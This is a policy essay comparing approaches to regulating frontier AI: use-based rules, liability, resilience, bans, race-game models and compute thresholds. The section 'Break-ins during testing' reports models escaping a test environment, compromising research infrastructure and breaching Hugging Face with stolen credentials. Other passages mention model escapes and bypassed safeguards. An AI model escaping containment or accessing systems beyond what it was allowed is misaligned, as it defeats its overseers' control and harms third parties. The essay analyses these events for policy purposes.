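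Everyone who depended on the two models lost them at once. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2023 about this kind of monoculture, in which many applications rely on one model. An attacker who finds a flaw in that model can exploit all of those applications, and employers who use the same hiring system may all reject the same applicant.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI, and each model has a 10 per cent chance of a disastrous flaw. If the hospitals all use the same model, the chance that all 1,000 fail together is 10 per cent. If they are split equally among ten independently built models, the average number of failures is still 100, but the chance that every hospital fails is one in ten billion.

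The critics' calculation supports the opposite conclusion if one flawed model is enough to harm everyone. If each developer has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing such a model, the chance of disaster is 10 per cent with one developer and about 65 per cent with ten. Having many developers protects society from failures that affect only a model's own users, but it increases the risk from an engineered disease or a model that permanently escapes control.

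### Rules on use

Howard would regulate the use of AI models but not their training. He defines use as making a model part of a system that can do something. A company that wanted AI to help treat patients would have to meet rules for high-risk uses. Anyone who connected an automated system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and the most dangerous connections would need a safety check or audit beforehand. These rules would reduce catastrophic risk by protecting the places where a model's output can do physical damage.

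Some American lawmakers have moved in this direction. According to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026), the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, while still letting states regulate deployment. In May, Colorado replaced a broad AI law with narrower duties, including disclosure and a right to human review of important decisions. Neither fully follows Howard's approach, and the federal draft also put duties on large developers.

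Terrorists will not comply with disclosure requirements, so rules on use can stop a deliberate attack only if an honest person, such as a laboratory manager, controls something the attacker needs.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulating use also moves the burden from the company that builds a model to the companies that adapt it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses the consequences in a game between two companies. A generalist builds a general-purpose system with safety level *a*. A specialist then adapts it to a field such as medicine and can raise the level to *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

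In the simplest version, revenue equals *b* and the generalist receives a share *s*. The generalist's profit is *sb* − *a*<sup>2</sup>, and the specialist's is (1 − *s*)*b* − (*b* − *a*)<sup>2</sup>. The squared terms are the costs of safety, and each further improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 and each company earns 0.1875. Now a law requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference before it can sell anything. The specialist pays for the whole 0.49 and is left with a profit of about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

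With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a minimum of 0.38 lowers it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by continuing to invest. Above 0.5, the minimum raises safety, although the specialist still pays most of the cost.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever the two companies share revenue in a game of this form, some weak rule on the specialist alone will backfire. Rules on both companies can work much better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not reliably agree to this by themselves, because the specialist would earn more by cutting back once the generalist had reached 0.5.

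This is a serious problem for a policy that regulates only use. It should also worry investors in small companies, because many specialists are start-ups, and in the example the specialist loses almost all of its profit under the weak rule. But the result does not support licensing in particular, because the game has a minimum standard but does not require anyone to wait for permission.

The game also assumes that customers pay for safety, which is less realistic for catastrophic risk. A hospital will pay for a system that makes fewer mistakes with its patients, but it has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a pandemic. If customers paid nothing for that kind of safety, companies would provide none without a law, so a weak rule could not reduce it. In the game, the specialist also cannot make the product less safe, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people can bypass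 an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further.

### Break-ins during testing

Howard argues that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with reduced safeguards. The models escaped the test environment, compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, as Underhill (2026) reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*.

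The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models combined stolen credentials with a previously unknown software flaw, according to Futurum's *So This Is How AIs Attack*. The damage was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. Anthropic's models have caused breaches too.

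A law that applied only when a company released a model, or when a hospital installed one, would not have covered these tests. Howard could reply that running a model with access to software and a network counts as use. That fits his definition, but it removes much of the distinction between use and development. Developers now train models partly by letting them act with software tools and rewarding success, so rules on use, defined this broadly, would apply inside the laboratory from an early stage.

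Such rules could require every developer to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, let inspectors check the isolation, and report any escape. Developers who followed them could begin work without permission. This seems to be the best form of the critics' position after July, and it is close to the FRONTIER Act's duties on internal use. Its weakness is that an inspector might arrive after a developer had run a badly isolated test, and one such test might be enough for some models to escape permanently.

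The critics also propose liability after harm. Howard would usually hold the person who misuses a tool responsible, rather than its maker. OpenAI was both maker and user, so even under his rule it should be held responsible for the break-in.

Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compares the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A jury convicted the worm's author, but he had released it deliberately. The law's main offences require that someone knowingly or intentionally gained access, and it is hard to identify anyone at OpenAI who meant to enter Hugging Face. A civil claim would be easier to win, but damages for five datasets and a clean-up would mean little to OpenAI. They would also be based on the harm done, although the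 models' escape matters more.

### Stronger defences

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for relying mainly on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A person who wants to start an epidemic needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. They can also track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to attempt an attack, to find gaps before real attackers do.

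Suppose an amateur attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting good instructions, a 10 per cent chance of buying the DNA and a 10 per cent chance of doing the laboratory work. The chance of succeeding at all three is one in a thousand. If a new model makes good instructions certain, that chance rises to one in a hundred. If better screening then cuts the chance of buying the DNA to 1 per cent, the overall chance returns to one in a thousand, whichever model the attacker used and wherever it was trained.

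For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, but they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had better access to the systems being tested. They concede that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

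They also concede that the American government has a poor record on resilience, which they blame on too many veto points and too much procedure. That record is awkward for critics who doubt that one agency could run a licensing system, because resilience needs many agencies, suppliers and local bodies to work well. Resilience also helps most against attacks that people have already imagined. Repairing a hospital's software would hinder an escaped model as well as a criminal, but nobody has a full list of what such a model might do.

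### Wide access as protection

Howard believes that most people would use powerful models to create and protect, and that society would be safer if independent experts in security and biology could study the best ones. The attack on Hugging Face gives his view some support. The company used a Chinese open model to help fend off the attack, according to a discussion in Tech Policy Press' *How the OpenAI Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took the breach as evidence that AI safety has to be worked out in the open, Futurum reports. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models.

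One successful defence does not show that open release is safer on balance, because attackers can download the same model. The balance probably differs between fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute, so wide access is easier to justify in computer security than in biology.

Open release is also permanent. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a bill cannot deal with catastrophic risk if it lets anyone publish any open model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points out that most users get open models from a few hosting sites or run them on rented computers, and that American law can reach those companies. This weakens the argument, often made by defenders of open models, that a ban would not work. According to the article, the real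 gap in enforcement is offshore, and closing it would require cooperation with China. A ban would therefore keep dangerous models from ordinary users more reliably than from a foreign government or a determined criminal.

### What the critics have conceded since 2023

Narayanan and Kapoor still oppose licensing, and their case has become stronger in one respect. In 2023 they thought a licence might gain a few years, but in their 2026 essay they put the gain at a few months at most, because rivals and open-weight models catch up quickly. They have, however, become more willing to accept milder measures. They regard voluntary testing before release as a modest step that could give defenders time to prepare, and they say restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. Narayanan told Persuasion, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential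 threats are a valid worry, although he expects AI's largest effects to take decades.

A delay of a few months may be worthwhile. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws and defenders need two months to repair the worst of them, a three-month delay prevents many attacks. The delay achieves nothing if the developer keeps the model's abilities secret, so defenders also need early access.

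Howard's essay has aged less well. He based his claim that "we have time" partly on a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. But he also wrote that no data allow definitive predictions about how far AI can go, which is a good reason not to rely on that forecast.

Federal policy has stayed close to the critics' view. The Hoover Institution notes that President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing expressly states that it must not be read as authority for mandatory licensing. Kapoor and Narayanan would set a high bar for any measure that acts on harm nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of government. A licensing law passed by Congress would follow that process, but it would still burden developers for what criminals might do with their models. Since July, however,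 criminal misuse has not been the only harm at issue, because OpenAI's models broke into another company while OpenAI itself was running them.

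## The case for keeping most developers out

The break-ins of July 2026 convinced some lawmakers that better rules on testing would not be enough. In September Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence. Sanders's office cited escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Supporters of such measures intend them to keep developers out.

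People who want to keep most developers out have two reasons, which lead to different policies. The first is that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI safely. If so, a careful developer may be almost as dangerous as a careless one, and nobody should build it, at least for now. The second is that rivalry makes every developer careless. In that case, a single developer, or several that cannot race each other, might be safe enough.

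### Bans, halts and authorised projects

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its sponsors have already changed their definition of the term. On 3 September, Sanders's Senate office defined it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A chatbot that equals an average person on many written tests might already qualify. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September, the definition required AI to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system that could disempower humanity.

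People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, means forced dissolution. Unlike a fixed daily fine, dissolution threatens a large company as much as a start-up.

The same bill would temporarily halt work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. The halt would therefore end in a form of licensing, but it could last for years if Congress were slow to fund the department.

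An earlier draft bill from Sanders's Senate office, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026), would stop the construction of new data centres, which developers need, until Congress passed AI safeguards. Officials could easily spot building sites that broke the ban. But companies that already own data centres could keep training models in them, so this kind of halt would be hardest on newcomers.

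A government could instead authorise one project, or a few, and keep everyone else out. It could encourage developers to merge, grant very few licences or run a project itself. Authorisation makes sense only if rivalry is the main problem, because a permit does not help if nobody can build the system safely.

The Los Angeles Times considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass, although some employees of AI companies support it. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Politicians are still proposing such restrictions after the election. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill against models that can improve themselves, which would apply until federal safeguards are in place. Senator-elect Abdul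 El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and AI self-improvement.

### Why more teams can mean more danger

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about rivalry in a simple mathematical form. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

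A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0 if the team does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that a team gains little by cutting safety.

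Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, because its own win would be worth *s* on average and a rival's would be worth *s*(1 − *e*). The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.

The cut in safety costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

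*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*. With *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and four choose 0.25, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. An extra team makes everyone less careful because each team now wins less often, and so pays less often for its own carelessness, while the benefit of cutting corners stays the same.

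The result depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take safety risks that strong teams don't need to take. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead of the second team, and its lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with enmity set to 0.5.

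| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 4 | Five teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

In the second row, the effect of extra teams reverses when skill matters more. Only a weak winner takes risks, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. At *µ* = 6 the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and they generally favour mergers.

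They also find that the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. Laws that make developers publish what their models can do could therefore make the race less safe, although a published safety plan reveals less about who is ahead.

The model assumes that any team can have complete safety if it accepts a lower score, so it cannot support the claim that nobody knows how to build such a system safely. A team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1 and never fail. If the best achievable level were 0.6, a single authorised project would still cause a disaster 40 per cent of the time. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts all the competitors equally. That assumption fits extinction but not a failure that ruins only the company responsible.

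### Why fear does not stop the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which developers don't slow down even as the possible disaster gets worse, provided that the winner gains enough. This is because a shared disaster hurts a developer no matter who causes it. If a rival is about to launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, a developer that launches an equally risky system first is in no more danger than before, and might win the prize.

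*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

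The model does not support every restriction on developers. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but when there are few firms it can also make them safer, because they can do more safety work. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model also supports creating a government project that puts safety first, since private firms might respond by being more careful. Such a project would reduce the danger despite adding a developer, so the number of developers alone is a poor guide to the risk.

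### One prize and three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a more detailed model, which makes it possible to compare exclusion with other remedies. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computation to spend on making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI surpasses top human experts at almost everything. A laboratory that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them own.

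When three laboratories are racing, a month's delay by one of them lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75 per cent, 0.25 points from waiting and 2.5 points from worse odds of winning. It will accept the delay only if this raises everyone's chance of survival by as much. But one laboratory slowing down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together. The laboratories therefore keep racing unless a month's joint delay would raise the chance of survival by about 8.3 per cent. A rule that slowed all three equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged, so they would accept the delay for a benefit of 0.25 per cent.

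| Arrangement | Computation spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, with one almost stopping voluntarily | 35% at the other two | Differs by laboratory | 57% |
| Three, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
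| Three under a common limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three under a common limit that allows 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Removing one of three racing laboratories lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common limit on all three lowers it by 69. So in this model, a government that can enforce a common limit has little reason to exclude anyone. Without an enforceable limit, excluding a laboratory helps, but two racing laboratories are still very dangerous.

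The effect of the number of laboratories also depends heavily on how Gan counts danger. Each laboratory races harder in a larger field mainly because it controls a smaller share of the total danger. The private cost of delay hardly changes, from about 2.5 per cent with two laboratories to 2.7 per cent with four. Gan's main version assumes that an extra laboratory adds no danger of its own at a given pace. If each one adds a fixed amount instead, a fourth laboratory need not make the others race harder. The total risk still rises in Gan's examples, because there are more places where something can go wrong.

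The percentages are illustrative. The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, a common limit reduces it to 3.8 per cent. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories spend half their computation on capability. The speed of the race is therefore an assumption, and the model calculates what would slow it.

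In this model, complete openness has the same effect as the common limit. If every laboratory published its findings on capability at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger its research added. Armstrong and colleagues find that information makes a race worse, but in their model teams learn who is ahead while keeping their methods secret, whereas in Gan's they share the methods too. Gan concedes that real releases fall short of this ideal, because they come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

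### What a halt could buy

In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a single laboratory could keep its monthly risk below a fixed limit without falling too far behind schedule. Gan models a rival only as the deadline, so the results don't directly bear on how many developers there should be, but they do show when a halt would be useful.

In the main example, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if the laboratory had learned nothing about safety. The danger would have to halve almost six times to meet the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all the computation goes to safety research, so the work would take about 17 months. The laboratory has 30 months, 18 for normal development and 12 of permitted delay. It can meet the limit in that time only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive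 as Gan's example supposes, and nobody has measured that productivity.

In one plan that comes close to this minimum, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original schedule a year late. Because its computing capacity quadruples during that year, the delayed schedule uses an eighth of that capacity instead of half, and the rest can go to more safety research. Even if that research is only 69 per cent as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers get nothing for the whole 30 months, which few companies could survive without outside money.

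A halt achieves much less if the laboratory only sells its existing products than if it also does more safety research. In Gan's example, the laboratory learns about safety at half the usual rate if it uses all its computation to serve customers, and at more than twice the usual rate if it moves its capability budget to safety research. The published summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no duty to do safety research during the halt, and adding one would make the halt more useful.

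### What a single project would put at risk

None of these models includes what the winner does next. A working AI counts as a success even if its owner uses it to rig elections or disarm every opponent. If the owner's rule became permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody had lost control of the AI. This is why the critics in the last section fear any limit on who may develop advanced AI. The danger is greatest with a single authorised project, because no rival could restrain it. Sanders himself objects to leaving the rules to a "handful of Big Tech CEOs". A ban for everyone avoids that problem, but a government project would only hand the power to officials.

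On Gan's figures, the same formula gives a laboratory with no rivals a 6 per cent risk of catastrophe, because it would choose the pace of the common limit. It would be as bad as two racing laboratories if it added a 50 per cent risk of permanent tyranny and they added none. But three laboratories under an enforced common limit also carry a 6 per cent risk, so any extra danger of tyranny counts against the single project. The best argument for a single project is that officials can watch one laboratory more easily than three, which matters because laboratories under a common limit could still gain by advancing in secret.

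A single project also relies on one approach to safety. Having several projects try different approaches lowers the risk if a reliable test can identify the sound ones before release, but raises it otherwise. If each approach has an independent 50 per cent chance of being sound, a single project has a 50 per cent chance of success. With three projects and a reliable test, the chance that at least one approach is sound is 87.5 per cent. Without the test, all three projects release their systems, and the chance that all are sound is 12.5 per cent.

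Independent researchers help to develop those tests, so safety research might become less productive if exclusion cut off their access to powerful models. If its productivity fell by half in Gan's example, no plan could meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The government could reduce this loss by giving outside researchers access to the authorised project, but the project would then have some control over its own critics.

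### When the other racers are abroad

The number of teams in the race model, *n*, includes foreign teams, which an American law cannot exclude. Suppose there are five teams in the world, three of them American, and no team knows anyone's capability. With *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the American teams merge, three teams remain and the chance falls to 33 per cent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and enmity rises to 1, the chance is 67 per cent, so a national project could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

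A foreign rival also limits how long anyone can wait. The 12-month limit in the last row of Gan's table is roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped. That limit raises the risk under a common rule from 6 to 47 per cent, so most of the benefit of coordination depends on what happens abroad.

Many people in the industry treat this as decisive. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international safety treaty seemed fanciful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both expressed support for slowing down if other countries did too, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's Senate office. The Sanders–Casar bill would make an international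 ban a goal of American policy, but its domestic ban would not depend on other countries' agreement.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that the usual argument treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. If one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so a halt at home might persuade them to slow down. This is plausible for a government that fears falling behind, but less so for one that sees a chance to take the lead. A halt is much more likely to work if each side can verify what the other is doing.

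### What happens when a rival drops out

In the race models, more rivals can increase the danger if finishing first brings a large prize and safety work takes time. This does not prove that real developers cut their precautions because a rival is close. Researchers could look for evidence when a leading developer leaves the market. If the models are right, its closest competitors should then test new systems for longer and use a larger share of their computation for safety. Developers far behind the leader should change less.

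Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos for only weeks in mid-2026, which was probably too short for such a test because companies plan releases months ahead. A merger or a long suspension would be better evidence. If the remaining developers took no more care after losing a close rival, the main argument for authorising only a few projects would fail, but the argument that nobody can build such systems safely would be unaffected.

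Researchers should also record who finds each serious flaw. Opponents of exclusion expect outsiders to find many flaws that the developer has missed, and in June Amazon, not Anthropic, alerted the White House to a way around Fable's safeguards. Exclusion would do little harm to safety if developers with fewer rivals test for longer and find most of the flaws themselves. But if outsiders keep finding the worst flaws, a single project would lose one of its best protections.

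## Do size thresholds catch the dangerous models?

A ban on superintelligence would bind everyone, but most other proposals exempt small developers by setting a threshold of computation, revenue or spending. Such thresholds are safe only if dangerous models come from large projects. The record so far is mixed. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to one of the largest developers. But much smaller projects now release open-weight models that match the best closed models of a few months earlier, and some used less computation than even the European threshold.

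### The case for counting computation

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the question in 2023, expect new abilities to appear first in models trained with enormous amounts of computation, because computation and ability are strongly correlated among models of the same type. The capabilities index from Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one score and shows this pattern. The larger of two Llama 2 models that Meta released in July 2023 took five times as much computation as the smaller and scored 113, compared with 105. GPT-4, from the same year, took about 26 times as much as the larger Llama and scored 126. Developers can also estimate how much computation a model will take before they start training it.

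A high threshold exempts most developers. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They came from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of them. The list also includes models from Inflection and Mistral, so a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would still cover some start-ups. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had numerical estimates above 10<sup>26</sup>, and Epoch called the estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

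Outsiders struggle to count the models above a size threshold because most well-known commercial developers do not publish how much computation they use (*Data-Centric AI Governance*, 2024). Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models were above the threshold. Where it had to infer computation from test scores, its estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2 on models with known totals. It estimated that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below it. A regulator could avoid this error if it had the power to demand the developer's records.

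The number of covered models will grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment levels off and 528 if investment booms and spreads to more developers. The projection leaves out secret models and counts a model and its later refinements as one. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 45 to 148 models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10<sup>25</sup>.

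Under Epoch's middle projection, a regulator would receive nearly 70 new models a year between 2027 and 2030. Many would be ordinary for their time. Epoch assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, so by 2030 a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would be thousands of times smaller than the largest.

### The same ability for less computation

A fixed threshold can also cover too few models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose the computation needed falls threefold a year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take 10<sup>26</sup>/3<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years, which reaches 10<sup>25</sup> when *t* = log 10/log 3, or after about 2.1 years. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

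Epoch's scores suggest that a threefold annual fall in the compute needed for a given score is not an extreme assumption. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 with about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024 with 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, less than a sixth as much. That implies a fall of at least 2.8-fold a year, although one pair of models is weak evidence for a trend.

Processors get cheaper at the same time. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years and the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the cost of that ability falls about 4.2-fold a year. An ability that cost $70 million in computation in 2024 would cost about $3.9 million in 2026 and $216,000 in 2028. A threshold still set at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would then exempt almost everyone who could build a model with that ability.

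More efficient training methods undermine a FLOP threshold as a way to find every model with a known dangerous ability, but weaken it much less as a way to find the first one. The largest developers can use the same methods, and a company that learns to do with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP what used to take 10<sup>26</sup> can usually do something new with 10<sup>26</sup>. *Data-Centric AI Governance* therefore goes too far when it cites these methods as a sign that FLOP thresholds are futile.

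Comparisons between developers are a bigger problem for size thresholds than the trend. On Epoch's figures, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and scored 148. xAI's Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 and took perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 86 times as much, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative. Even if efficiency improved sixfold a year, six months of progress would explain only about a 2.4-fold difference. The rest must come from better methods, copying or errors in the figures.

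It also estimates, again speculatively, that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, took 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. If so, the model fell below the American threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would not have required a report on it. A size threshold can therefore miss a leading model from one of the largest developers, as well as small projects.

### Computation that the threshold leaves out

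Some of a model's ability now comes from computation after the main training run. Epoch AI finds that since the first reasoning models, such as o1-mini, came out in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Heim and Koessler's choice to leave later training out of the count is harder to defend now than in 2024. The Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 that its GLM-5.3 had the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from later training. *GLM-5.3* (2026), a post on noze's company blog, quotes the announcement, but nobody seems to have checked the claim independently. The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap by counting later training.

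Thresholds on training computation cannot count the computation later used to answer users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example of what that computation costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), where one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would almost certainly succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because a weaker model may get stuck at the same step every time, but many cheap attempts still partly make up for lower capability.

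Developers can also distill a larger, stronger model by training a new model on its answers. The new model gains some of the original's ability without repeating the expensive training. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention the computation another company used to train the original. The Decoder reports that an American official has accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws. If the accusation is true, distillation may pass on general ability more readily than the most dangerous skills.

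Specialised biological models escape general size thresholds because they are small. LawAI's paper *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP training run cost about $70,000 in computation at 2024 prices, which a university laboratory could afford. Epoch looked for biological models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and found none. The FRONTIER Act would exclude specialised biological models at any size, because it covers only models with broad training data and a general purpose.

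Lowering the general threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> would not be a sensible solution, because in 2025 Epoch already knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed that level. A separate threshold for biological data would burden far fewer developers, and developers could easily tell whether it applied to them.

Developers might also present one training run as several smaller ones to stay below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

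### How far behind the open models are

How much these gaps matter depends on how soon other developers catch up with the frontier. Epoch measured this for open-weight models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This test favours open-weight models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of repeated recalculations of the scores. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag would be six months. The true lag may be longer still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

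AISI measured hacking ability directly. It gave models 70 short tasks, from exercises for technically minded novices to problems for experts, and also tested them in simulated company networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the simulated networks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months.

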